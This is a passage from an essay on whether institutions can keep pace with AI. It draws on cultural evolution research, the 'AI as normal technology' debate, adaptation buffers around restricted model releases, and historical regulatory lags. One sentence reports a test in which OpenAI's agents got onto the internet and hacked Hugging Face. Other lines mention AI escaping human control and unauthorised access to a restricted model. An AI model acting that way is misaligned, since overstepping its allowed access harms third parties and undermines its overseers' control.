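| About a month | 1% | 1% |
| 1 year | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 years | 42% | 6% |

Culture is already ahead after a year, but most of its lead builds up over longer intervals. On the fitted lines, rates of change fall roughly as Δt^−0.6 for technologies and Δt^−0.8 for animals, where Δt is the length of the interval. Total change is the rate multiplied by Δt, so it grows as about Δt^0.4 for technologies and Δt^0.2 for animals. Over an interval 1,000 times longer, technologies change about 16 times as much as they did over the shorter one, and animals only about four times as much.

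The near tie at short intervals also makes biological evolution look faster relative to culture than it is, because the animals that changed measurably within months had short lives. When Perreault recalculated the rates as change per generation, using 20 years for a human generation, culture was faster at every interval. Boyd and colleagues put the difference at about 50-fold.

The true difference may be larger. When tools change abruptly, archaeologists often can't tell whether the locals adopted a new design or newcomers replaced them, so the sample probably misses some of the fastest cultural changes. Size is also a crude measure of how much a tool has changed, since a switch from stone points to steel ones may hardly alter their length but matters a great deal to the hunter.

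### Pop songs and finches

A later study, *The pace of modern culture* (2020), seemed to contradict Perreault. Lambert and colleagues measured how fast features such as loud guitars, engine power and the topics of novels changed, much as a biologist tracks the length of beaks. According to Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, they used 17,094 American hit songs from 1960 to 2010, 2,210 car models, 2,203 nineteenth-century novels and 170,577 clinical articles from the British Medical Journal. These features changed about as fast as those of Darwin's finches, scarlet tiger moths and other animals that biologists had studied because they evolve visibly within decades.

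Armand Leroi, one of the researchers, said that "the songs change but the music kind of stays the same". He thinks audiences want something a little new but mostly familiar, and producers give it to them. When the charts have had little guitar rock for some years, it sounds fresh again, and musicians imitate it until listeners tire of it. The music changes plenty from year to year, but much of that change cancels out.

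Perreault replied in Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020) that the animals had generations of about one year. He thought the researchers should have asked how fast moths and snails would evolve if they lived as long as people. Leroi answered that a song has a generation too, since the songs it inspires take about a year to write, produce and release. But he agreed that even the slowest-changing objects in the study evolved faster than human bodies. He also expected computers, for which the team had no data, to evolve very fast.

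So the two men agree on the point that counts against Hawking. Leroi's result is less encouraging for institutions, because it shows that a field can constantly produce new work and still drift back to where it was. But the medical articles show a weakness in the method. The journal's general topics were often the same after 50 years, although treatments had developed rapidly. Counting topics misses that kind of progress, which is the kind institutions need.

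### How far people spread

In *Cultural evolution accelerated human range expansion*, Perreault (2026) asked how long an ordinary mammal would need to spread as far as people have. According to Arizona State University's *How humans took over the planet*, he collected range maps for nearly 6,000 species of land mammals and grouped the species into genera, families and orders. He then worked out how the area a group covers is related to its age, number of species and variety of body sizes.

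From those relationships, he estimated that a typical group of mammals would need about 88 million years to reach the range that humans reached in about 300,000, or some 300 times as long. The group would also have split into about 2,200 species in that time, according to Scientific American's *Humans conquered the planet 300 times faster than genetic evolution can explain*. Humans remained one species, and all eight billion of them together have less genetic diversity than some single populations of chimpanzees.

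Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution at the University of Exeter, told the magazine that the cause might instead be cooperation, language, individual intellect or some mixture of these. The method can't separate them, because it measures only how much faster humans spread than would be expected from genes alone. Franklin's men are evidence that individual intellect isn't the whole explanation. Language and cooperation are also at least partly cultural, since people learn their language and many of their habits of cooperation from others. But the method gives an average over 300,000 years, which is little guide to how fast humans adapt in any particular decade.

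### Long stasis and sudden change

Institutions seem to change unevenly. *Tempo and Mode in Cultural Macroevolution* (Turchin and Gavrilets, 2021) reviewed research based on Seshat, a databank of features of past societies, such as their size and layers of government. The review found long periods of apparent stasis broken by rapid change. The most important driver of large changes was contact between states and other self-governing societies, which fought and competed but also traded ideas and copied what worked elsewhere.

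Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues used the same databank to test 17 possible causes of growing social complexity, in more than 100,000 combinations. The best-supported model combined more productive farming with new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BCE. A society with cavalry on its border had a strong reason to organise itself better, because it might not survive otherwise.

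*Mathematical Models of the Evolution of Institutions* (Gavrilets and Currie, 2023) describes a simulation that shows why the threat may matter so much. Each simulated society either has or lacks ten institutional traits that help it win battles and hold together. The traits change at random, but a society loses one more easily than it gains one. The traits spread when societies compete, because those with more of them win, but they never become more common without competition. The programmers chose the simulation's assumptions, so it doesn't prove that real institutions need competition, but it shows how good institutions can decay when nothing selects for them.

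Some of the stasis may be only apparent. Archaeologists have found smaller bursts of change within the long quiet periods of the stone-tool record, according to *Game-Changing Innovations*. *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information* notes that researchers have seldom measured the pace of cultural change directly, and that a new form can look sudden when it is the sum of many small changes.

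The pattern offers some hope, since an institution that has barely changed for decades may still change quickly under enough pressure. In spring 2020, schools in many countries moved their teaching online within weeks. But researchers studying early states often have only one observation per century, so a change they call "rapid" could take several generations.

Selection between societies also requires some to fail while others survive and learn from the failure. This can work for AI when the harm is local, such as when one country botches its use of AI in welfare offices. It works badly if most countries rely on the same few AI systems and those systems go wrong everywhere at once.

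### Culture in place of genes

Waring and Wood go further than Boyd and colleagues, arguing that culture is replacing genes as the main way humans adapt because it usually solves a problem before natural selection can. They call this cultural preemption. Surgeons deliver babies who could not otherwise be born safely, and opticians correct poor eyesight. Selection against the underlying genes then weakens, so later generations need surgeons and opticians more. For example, a daughter born by caesarean section is more likely to need one herself.

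To track the change, they propose an index:

T_P = η²_C / (η²_C + η²_G)

where η²_C is the share of the differences between people that culture explains and η²_G the share that genes explain. The index would be zero if only genes mattered and one if only culture did. Waring and Wood judge that humans have recently entered the stage in which preemption is common but are still far from the end of it, because genes continue to shape human traits strongly. This is a reading of many examples, not a measured value of the index, and they describe their theory as one that researchers still have to test.

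If they are right, Hawking misplaced the danger, which would be that human institutions can't adapt. The slow pace of genetic change matters less each century, while people depend more and more on hospitals, schools and governments. In the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*, Waring says the future of the species may increasingly depend on how strong and adaptable its societies are.

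### From tools to institutions

These studies don't by themselves show that institutions can keep up with AI, because AI is also a product of culture. Researchers learn methods from one another, improve them and publish the results, and people who have never met them build on the work the same week. The speed of cultural change therefore helps AI advance as well as helping institutions adapt. The question that matters is the one Ogburn asked in 1922, whether a culture's rules and organisations can keep up with its tools.

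A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months changes at about 2.3 million darwins, the unit Perreault used. That is nearly four times the rate of his fastest-changing arrowheads and about 50 times the typical rate for technologies over such a short interval. The comparison is loose, because a time horizon measures performance and his rates measure changes in size. Comparing institutions with AI also requires knowing whether his findings extend to social norms, institutions and political structures, and how they compare with the performance of modern information technology. Perreault wrote that both were unclear.

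Even tools can take a long time to develop. Boyd and colleagues describe how North American blacksmiths turned the European trade axe into the modern felling axe by making the blunt end heavier and flatter, a small change that took at least a century to arise and spread. The modern ship's rudder took more than 500 years to develop. When Mediterranean shipbuilders first hung a rudder on the stern in the fourteenth century, it sat in the turbulent water behind the hull and made ships hard to steer. It worked well only after builders had also added masts, straightened the sternpost and streamlined the back of the ship. Similarly, a new law can work poorly if the agency that enforces it has no inspectors who understand the technology.

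Institutions also face a coordination problem that most tools don't. A blacksmith could adopt the better axe on his own, but a rule is of little use until others follow it too. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in a single night in September 1967, but its parliament had approved the change four years earlier, and more than 80% of voters had opposed it in a 1955 referendum. This should be an easy case, because everyone gains when all drivers keep to the same side. Gavrilets and Currie point out that many institutions benefit some people more than others, and in several of the models they review, powerful groups set the rules to suit themselves. Those groups may block a reform that would help everyone else.

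The theory also implies that culture can keep up with change only up to a certain speed. In Boyd and Richerson's models, copying others helps when the world changes too fast for genes to adapt but slowly enough that what others have learned is still true. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* suggests that the unstable climate of the last ice age gave humans their advantage for this reason, but that climate varied over centuries and millennia. If AI changes the work of a tax office every few months, a new inspector gains less from copying an experienced one, whose methods may already be out of date. People then have to experiment for themselves, which is slower and loses the main advantage of culture.

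Defenders of the cultural view can reply that institutions don't depend on slow copying from old to young, because they can hire people who already know the new methods. *Population turnover, behavioral conservatism, and rates of cultural evolution* (Dyble and Micheletti, 2024) models animal groups in which newcomers replace experienced members. Even newcomers who knew nothing useful could speed up adaptation if they were more willing to learn from others than the old members were, and if learning happened more than twice as fast as turnover. This may partly explain why new agencies sometimes handle a new technology better than old ones, though nobody has tested the model on regulators.

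### Culture can change for the worse

Cultural evolution favours whatever spreads, whether or not it helps people or their institutions. In Waring and Wood's example, the first generations of farmers were less healthy and worse fed than the foragers before them, but farming supported large, well-armed states, which spread over most of the world. Competition between groups selected for strength in war at the expense of their members. Kulveit and colleagues fear a similar outcome if companies and governments replace their people with AI because their rivals do.

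Fast change can also destroy knowledge that people don't realize they have. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide, and people make it safe to eat by long soaking and toasting. A cook who skipped some steps might not notice a problem, because cyanide can do serious harm over the years in amounts too small to taste. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* uses this case to show that some traditions survive only if people resist the temptation to improve them.

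Institutions also have hidden functions. Gavrilets and Currie cite the irrigated rice terraces of Bali, where religious custom determines which fields get water and when. Simulations showed that this schedule also controls pests, because neighbouring fields lie fallow together and the pests starve. In the 1970s, officials who saw only the ritual told farmers to plant as often as they could, and pests then ravaged the crops. A parliament that scraps old procedures to keep pace with AI runs the same risk. Some are merely slow, but others may prevent harms that people have forgotten about because the procedures work.

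### AI systems as participants in culture

Until recently, only people invented, passed on and chose between cultural traits. In *Machine culture*, Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues (2023) argue that AI systems now do all three. They produce new images, texts and strategies; chatbots pass on what earlier generations knew; and social media algorithms determine which posts people see and therefore which they can copy.

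The best-measured example is the board game Go. The program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and its successor AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength in three days by playing 4.9 million games against itself, without studying any human games. Researchers then used a similar program to grade professional players' moves since 1950. The players' decisions had barely improved in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory, but they improved sharply after it. Players copied some of the program's moves and also developed moves that neither people nor AlphaGo had played before.

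This is the clearest evidence that AI can speed up human learning as well as outpace it. The players didn't catch up with the programs, but they didn't need to, since professionals still compete against one another. But the conditions were unusually good. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, a program can grade any move immediately, and each player can adopt a better move without anyone's permission. A court that wanted to improve its sentencing would first have to agree on what counts as a better sentence, and might wait years to see the results.

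AI can also help worse ideas spread. Brinkmann and colleagues note that companies often design recommendation algorithms to hold users' attention, which can favour posts that provoke disgust or moral outrage. People who post then learn what gets seen and produce more of it. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) adds that recommendation algorithms and generative models speed up the spread of culture between contemporaries. Ideas can then reach people before anyone has had time to find out whether they are good.

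*Memetic Capture* (2026) extends the concern to culture made by AI. Beliefs and customs that harm people have tended to die out when they ruined the communities that kept them going. If AI agents come to produce, choose and pass on most culture themselves, a harmful custom could keep spreading even as it ruins communities, because the agents don't get ill or go hungry. The paper defines memetic capture as the point at which cultural evolution no longer mainly serves people and people can no longer tell that it doesn't. So far this is possible only in principle, since people still choose which AI products to use.

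Institutions may also find it harder to predict change. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) argues that forecasts of culture are getting worse. Language models let researchers describe a culture's current state in great detail, but companies use the same models to build agents that then change the culture. The paper compares this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, by which measuring a particle's position more exactly leaves its momentum less certain. The comparison is only an analogy and doesn't quantify how much accuracy is lost. But a regulator who knows in detail how people use AI in the spring could still write a rule that no longer fits by the autumn.

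## The case that slow adoption of AI gives institutions time

Rapid progress in AI laboratories matters less to a regulator if firms, schools and hospitals take years to use the results. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity and the internet, which changed most of the economy but took decades to do so. They think people can stay in control of AI and adapt to it in much the same way.

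### From the laboratory to the workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of a technology into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products, such as an editor that helps programmers write code. Then people begin to use the products. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan separates this early adoption by individuals from the later adaptation of organisations, customs and laws. Each stage has its own speed limit, and adaptation is usually the slowest. They argue that AI's benefits and harms come mainly from its use, so it affects society at the pace it spreads, however fast laboratories develop it.

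Speeding up one part of a process can save no more time than that part takes. This limit, known as Amdahl's law, also applies to the adoption of new technology. Suppose a technology needs two years of invention, three of product development and 15 of learning and reorganisation. If AI cut the invention time to zero, the whole process would still take 18 years.

Work changes even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts what people will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, partly because newer models are harder to check. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its training data included whether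 a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting the disease from the treatment.

Practice in the real world also takes time. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars drove on more roads and collected better data. This process took more than two decades because developers couldn't let the cars learn by crashing.

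Narayanan and Kapoor have since described where this reasoning could fail. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote, Narayanan (2026) said the framework holds unless something breaks the pattern, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems that then do the same. He doesn't expect any laboratory milestone to put everyone suddenly out of work. The two had explained why in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), arguing that a system that improves its own design still can't remove limits outside it, though they granted that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves such self-improvement.

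In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, repeated that human and organisational change sets the pace, but added that institutions need serious reform. For example, even if AI finds a new drug quickly, the drug must still go through years of clinical trials. People who doubt that AI will soon cure most diseases often end their argument there, but Kapoor and colleagues ask whether regulators could make the trials faster without making them less safe. Slow institutions give people time to adapt to AI, but they also delay its benefits.

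### How factories adapted to the electric motor

The main historical evidence comes from the economic historian Paul David. In 1990, when economists were puzzled that computers had not raised productivity, he pointed out that electricity had been just as slow to raise it. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but the gains from electricity hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories.

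In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned shafts that ran the length of the building, and belts connected each machine to a shaft. Owners put the machines that needed most power close to the engine and built several storeys high to keep the shafts short. When they first bought electric motors, many replaced the engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts. They saved little, since the whole system still had to turn even when only a few machines were working.

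The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, put them all on one floor and stop one without stopping the rest. But this required new buildings, different training and a different kind of worker, with more freedom to decide how to do the job. Managers had to experiment to find out what worked, and an owner whose old factory still made money had good reason to wait until it wore out. Manufacturing productivity finally rose quickly in the 1920s.

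A bank that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps the same forms, approvals and departments is like an early electrified factory that replaced its steam engine with one big motor and kept its old layout. The comparison supports the claim that reorganising takes longer than buying the technology, but it doesn't show that AI will take 40 years, as factory electrification did. AI runs on computers and phones that people already own, so firms don't need to wait for a building to wear out. AI can also help write the new procedures. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them on average 45 years after invention, but that the newer ones spread faster.

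### Using AI and reorganising around it

Surveys of AI's spread give very different results depending on whether they measure how many people have used it or how those people's work has changed.

| Group and date | Use of AI | How far AI has entered the work |
|---|---|---|
| American adults, August 2024 (Bick, Blandin and Deming) | 40% | 0.5–3.5% of working hours |
| American adults, August 2025 (the same economists) | 55% | 5.7% of working hours |
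| Organisations in many countries, 2024 (McKinsey, a consulting firm) | 71% use generative AI regularly | about 15% have fundamentally redesigned any workflows |
| American doctors, 2024 (American Medical Association) | a majority | about 12% ask a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis |

Generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while personal computers had reached only 20% after three. But most people used AI so seldom that economists estimated a gain in labour productivity of only 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, a quarter of the share of working hours spent using it. Both the number of users and the hours of use are rising, but Narayanan and Kapoor think AI may have spread more slowly than the personal computer if we count hours, especially since a computer cost far more to try. Critics dispute such measures, for example in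 *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026).

The figures for firms also need careful reading. McKinsey's respondents mostly work at companies large enough to employ managers who answer such surveys. The US Census Bureau, which also samples small firms, found that the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in late 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. Governments have started from a lower base. The US Government Accountability Office counted 282 uses of generative AI at selected federal agencies in 2024, up from 32 the year before, but a small trial can count as a use.

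Narayanan and Kapoor write in their guide that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may not use it. Nearly a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of users chose one on a given day. The technology publisher O'Reilly puts the share at under 1% for free users and under 7% for paying users.

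Some barriers to adoption are low. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which automatically switched to a thinking model for some requests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that within days daily use of thinking models had reached 7% among free users and 24% among paying ones. People no longer had to select a thinking model from a menu they had been ignoring. A similar product change can't redesign a hospital's procedures, however.

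Impressions from late 2026 still suggest that AI is spreading slowly. In *When will average people feel AI’s impact?*, Lambert (2026) called AI "a rounding error in everyday life", although he is an AI researcher. Vinsel (2026) told a conference of historians, in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, that people were adopting generative AI in the most normal way imaginable.

AI companies are a clear exception to slow adoption. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. The company's engineers are experts, their work is already digital, and they can change how they do it without outside approval. Other software firms have most of these advantages, but hospitals and courts have almost none.

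Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming part of the core operations of American critical infrastructure, and that its adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. This is the most direct challenge to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because operators of power grids, water systems and other essential services should also be slow adopters if danger makes organisations cautious. Both accounts could be partly right, since even fairly slow adoption can outpace safeguards that hardly change.

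### How a society adapts

Slow adoption of AI helps only if people use the extra time to adapt. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from AI, given the capabilities that exist and how widely they have spread. In the same sense, building flood defences is adaptation to climate change, while cutting emissions deals with its cause.

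They trace harm along a chain that runs from development and diffusion to use, then to an initial harm and its wider impact. Adaptation can break the chain at any of the last three points. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, in order to steal weapon designs and sell them to a foreign government:

- Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive. The manufacturer can hide its employees' names and contact details, and the state can make punishment likely.
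- Defence makes the attempt fail. The manufacturer can train staff to spot such emails, and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens the designs, so that fooling one person isn't enough.
- Remedy limits the damage after a theft. If the manufacturer has put some false designs on its servers, the buyer can't tell which ones to trust.

Remedies for an attack on a power grid would include backup generators in hospitals and regular drills for restarting the network. The approach appeals mainly because none of these measures requires control over who has AI. Bernardi and colleagues expect such control to get harder because training costs fall. The computing needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million at least, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing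 than GPT-3 did.

A society adapts by repeatedly assessing risks, choosing responses, putting them into practice and measuring whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to do this resilience. They don't say how long one cycle takes, but their own example is discouraging, since governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. They also warn that AI could create problems faster than institutions can solve them and that some damage may be irreversible, so they want companies to release their most advanced systems in stages.

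### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains what a staged release can and can't achieve, starting from the same fall in costs. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, but reaching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. To keep a dangerous ability away from terrorists permanently, a government would have to watch more and more people, with less and less success.

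She proposes instead to use the adaptation buffer, the period between when a dangerous capability first appears and when it becomes widely available. During this period, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They can rework the security of water and power companies, add the best models to defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA or stockpile masks. Companies can lengthen the buffer by keeping new models private for longer. Better forecasts also help by letting defenders start before the capability exists.

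A buffer of fixed length becomes harder to use as AI speeds up. If openly available models trail the best ones by six months, and time horizons double every 3.6 months, the best models' horizons roughly triple during each buffer. Defenders would still be preparing for one threat when the next arrived. Toner doesn't like the world's chances if several new threats come within a few years. She notes that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She also doesn't expect buffers to help much against AI systems that escape human control.

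### Attackers don't need to reorganise

Narayanan and Kapoor never claimed that slow adoption protects against every danger. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, May 2026), they wrote that their argument about jobs relies on slow diffusion but their argument about misuse does not, because an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. Their misuse argument depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability. They estimate that publicly available models trail the best models by a few months at most.

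Defenders have failed to use a gap of that length before. On 14 March 2017, Microsoft released a free patch for a flaw in Windows. On 12 May, 59 days later, the WannaCry worm used the same flaw to lock computers around the world, and it disrupted about a third of National Health Service trusts in England. The hospitals could have protected their computers by installing the patch.

Anthropic deliberately created a buffer in April 2026 by limiting access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged to be too much better at hacking than earlier models to offer to everyone. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months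 ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

How long this buffer lasted depends on what counts as its end. Unauthorised users from an online forum got into Mythos within weeks, according to *AI #165*, an issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter. On 9 June, about two months after the restricted release, Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, so ordinary customers were not supposed to get Fable's full hacking ability. Epoch AI's estimate of a seven-month lead suggests, roughly, that a rival model without such safeguards would have appeared around November if the trend held, and that models anyone can download would have followed some months later.

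The buffer therefore lasted between a few weeks and most of a year. Even a few weeks was useful to the organisations in Project Glasswing, because they had the model and the staff to act on what it found. Kapoor and Narayanan call such programmes important but insufficient, since schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices are poorly defended and mostly lack the capacity to act on such findings. In *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) report that AI's boosters and its fiercest critics now agree that cyber disruptions will become a regular part of life.

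### What defenders gain

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that defenders have coped with a similar jump before. Programs called fuzzers feed software huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks. They are free to download and for years have found flaws on a scale no person could match. Fuzzers became mainly defensive tools because a software company can examine its own code more deeply than an outsider can, and can fix what it finds. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down the biggest shopping sites. But companies responded with better browsers, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws, and governments did not have to restrict access to computers.

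Software makers can probably do this again with AI. Their customers have a harder task because of the slow diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves described in 2025. A criminal can use a new model on the day it comes out, but a hospital that wants AI to protect its network has to find the money, test the product and install fixes without switching off equipment that patients need. Slow diffusion gives hospital staff years to adjust to AI in their own work, but it also leaves the hospital's network exposed.

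### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* does not name the algorithms or disclose the methods. The companies told the US government first and say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to the news site The Record. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

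No member of the public had used either model, so this risk appeared before diffusion began. Secrecy now gives institutions time, but it may not last long, because if two companies could reach such results separately, a third probably can too. Secrecy also can't protect encrypted messages that spies can record today and keep until they learn how to read them.

Fortunately, replacements were ready. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had asked for new kinds of encryption in 2016, because it expected quantum computers to break the old ones eventually, and it published the first finished standards in August 2024. The companies say the weaknesses they found don't affect those standards. American officials had planned to phase out the older methods by 2035. On 2 December, three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive US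 networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch. Both companies have brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027.

For everyone else, changing encryption means updating browsers, bank systems, payment terminals and devices that nobody has touched for years. This kind of diffusion can be very slow. In 2005, researchers in China showed a weakness in SHA-1, a method that browsers used to check whether a website was genuine. Browser makers didn't stop accepting it until 2017.

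### Which risks wait for adoption

Slow adoption delays the harms that come from relying on AI. Employers can't replace large numbers of workers until they have reorganised the work, and the loss of bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues fear would require governments and companies to replace workers across the economy. The slow adoption of the electric motor is a fair guide to the timing of these risks, so most institutions probably have years to adapt. Programmers may have much less time if other firms adopt AI for programming as quickly as Anthropic has.

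A capable attacker needs only access to a model, so slow adoption doesn't delay cyberattacks. Some harm doesn't even require outside users. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) discusses a case in which OpenAI's own agents got onto the internet during a test and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

Biological attacks don't depend on firms adopting AI either, but they also involve slow steps. An attacker who gets good advice from a model still has to obtain materials and specialised equipment, and needs practical skill that is hard to learn from text. Governments can act on those steps now, for instance by requiring DNA synthesis companies to check what customers order. Such checks would also work against attackers who had never used AI, and the next model would not make them obsolete.

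## How long regulators took to respond to earlier technologies

Regulators' record with earlier technologies is the best available guide to whether they will use the time that slow AI adoption gives them. But the length of any regulatory lag depends on which events we choose as its start and end.

In aviation, the length of the lag depends heavily on the starting date. The Wright brothers first flew in December 1903, and the United States had no federal law on air safety until the Air Commerce Act of May 1926, a lag usually given as 23 years. But hardly anyone flew as a passenger for most of that time. The first scheduled airline opened in 1914, carrying one passenger at a time across Tampa Bay in Florida, and closed within months. Counting from then gives a lag of 12 years. The lag is only three months if counted from February 1926, when private companies began flying the mail under regular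 government contracts.

The end date is equally debatable. The 1926 act let the Department of Commerce license pilots and inspect aircraft, but Congress did not create an independent aviation agency with full authority over safety until 1958, after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. Measured to 1958, the lag was 55 years. Britain passed a law against dangerous flying in 1911, before it had any airlines.

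Lawmakers sometimes act before a harm occurs, which makes the lag negative. Nevada passed a law on driverless cars in 2011, six years after robot cars first completed a desert race run by the US military's research agency and seven years before a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian.

The fairest point to start timing an institution's response is probably the first serious harm or credible warning, because nobody could reasonably have asked for a rule before then. The fairest point to stop is the first rule that worked, though identifying that rule takes more judgement.

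### An estimate from 2013

In notes from June 2013, the independent researcher Gwern Branwen tried to work out how quickly Western governments respond to new technology. He distinguished this regulatory lag from regulatory delay, the time a workable technology spends waiting for legal permission. Almost all the research he found concerned industries that governments already regulated closely, such as utilities and insurance, so he made rough estimates of his own.

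People began hacking the American telephone network in the mid-1960s, and Congress passed its main law against computer crime in 1986. High-frequency trading became possible in 1998 and grew sharply from 2005. Regulators introduced new trading halts within weeks of a market crash in 2010, but the United States still had no statute on high-frequency trading in 2013. Nevada's driverless-car law didn't settle who should pay after a car accident. Gwern concluded that responses take about as long as political cycles, and that AI could advance for five years or more without any meaningful political control.

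A few cases picked by one person can't establish a typical lag. None of them threatened the state itself, and governments may treat such threats as more urgent. His conclusion fits legislatures better than regulators, since an agency that didn't need a new law introduced the trading halts quickly.

### Steamboat boilers

Steamboats led to the first federal safety law in the United States. Boilers began killing people on the western rivers in 1816, and by one historian's estimate explosions killed about 3,270 people across the country by 1848. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes how Congress responded to successive disasters. After an explosion killed 13 people in New York harbour in 1824, a bill to look into banning high-pressure boilers failed in the House. After about 60 people died near Memphis in 1830, the government paid the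 Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to study boilers, which historians consider the first federal grant for scientific research, but a bill to require inspections failed in 1832. Congress passed a law within three months of the *Moselle* explosion, which killed 151 people near Cincinnati in April 1838.

The law did little good. Boat owners paid an inspector $5 a visit, which was his only income from the job, and the law gave him no criteria for judging a boiler. A boiler could look sound and still burst, so even an honest inspection achieved little without a pressure test.

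*Gently Down the Stream*, a 2002 Harvard paper, gives three reasons for the delay: steamboat owners opposed regulation, people disagreed about why boilers exploded, and many in Congress doubted that the Constitution let them interfere with private property. Better communication might have settled the disagreement about explosions sooner. By 1836 the Franklin Institute's researchers had blown up test boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that water inside a hot boiler broke down into explosive hydrogen. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report on the research, and the arguments continued for more than a decade.

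Congress passed a much stronger law in 1852. It created a federal inspection service, licensed pilots and engineers, and required a yearly test in which inspectors filled each boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* counts more than 700 deaths from seven explosions in the eight months before the act. That count may be too high, since the figures Langlois and colleagues use imply fewer than 400 deaths on the western rivers in 1851 and 1852 together.

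To find out whether the laws worked, they fitted an equation to the explosions on the western rivers from 1825 to 1860:

ln E = a + b·t + c·ln A + d·ln L + e·R

E is the number of explosions per million miles travelled by passengers and crew, t the year, A the average age of the boats and L a measure of crowding. R is 1 from 1853 onwards and 0 before. They estimated the coefficient e at −1.05, which means the explosion rate after the 1852 act was about 35% of what it would otherwise have been (exp(−1.05) = 0.35). A similar variable for the 1838 act never had a statistically significant effect.

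The estimate for 1852 could be too generous. Glass water gauges and pumps that kept filling the boiler while the boat was stopped came into wide use at about the same time. The explosion rate had also fallen about fivefold between the late 1820s and about 1850, without effective regulation. But the distance people travelled grew much faster than the risk fell. Explosions on the western rivers killed 30 people in 1825 and 150 in 1851, so the public saw a growing problem even though each journey had become safer.

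### Cars and computer crime

In 1899, a car in New York became the first to kill an American pedestrian. States soon introduced speed limits and licences, but no federal law set safety standards for car design until September 1966. By then more than 1.5 million Americans had died on the roads. Carmakers and safety campaigns had mostly blamed drivers. Crashes also usually killed only one or two people at a time, so no single disaster forced Congress to act.

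That changed after the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965. General Motors hired detectives to investigate his private life, and its president had to apologise to a Senate committee in March 1966. Congress passed the safety act less than six months later, with no votes against it.

It is less clear how much the new standards improved safety. Deaths per million vehicle miles had already fallen by about 70% between the mid-1920s and 1967, or 2.8% a year. They then fell by about 3.6% a year until 1987. The standards probably contributed to the faster decline, but so did better roads and emergency medicine.

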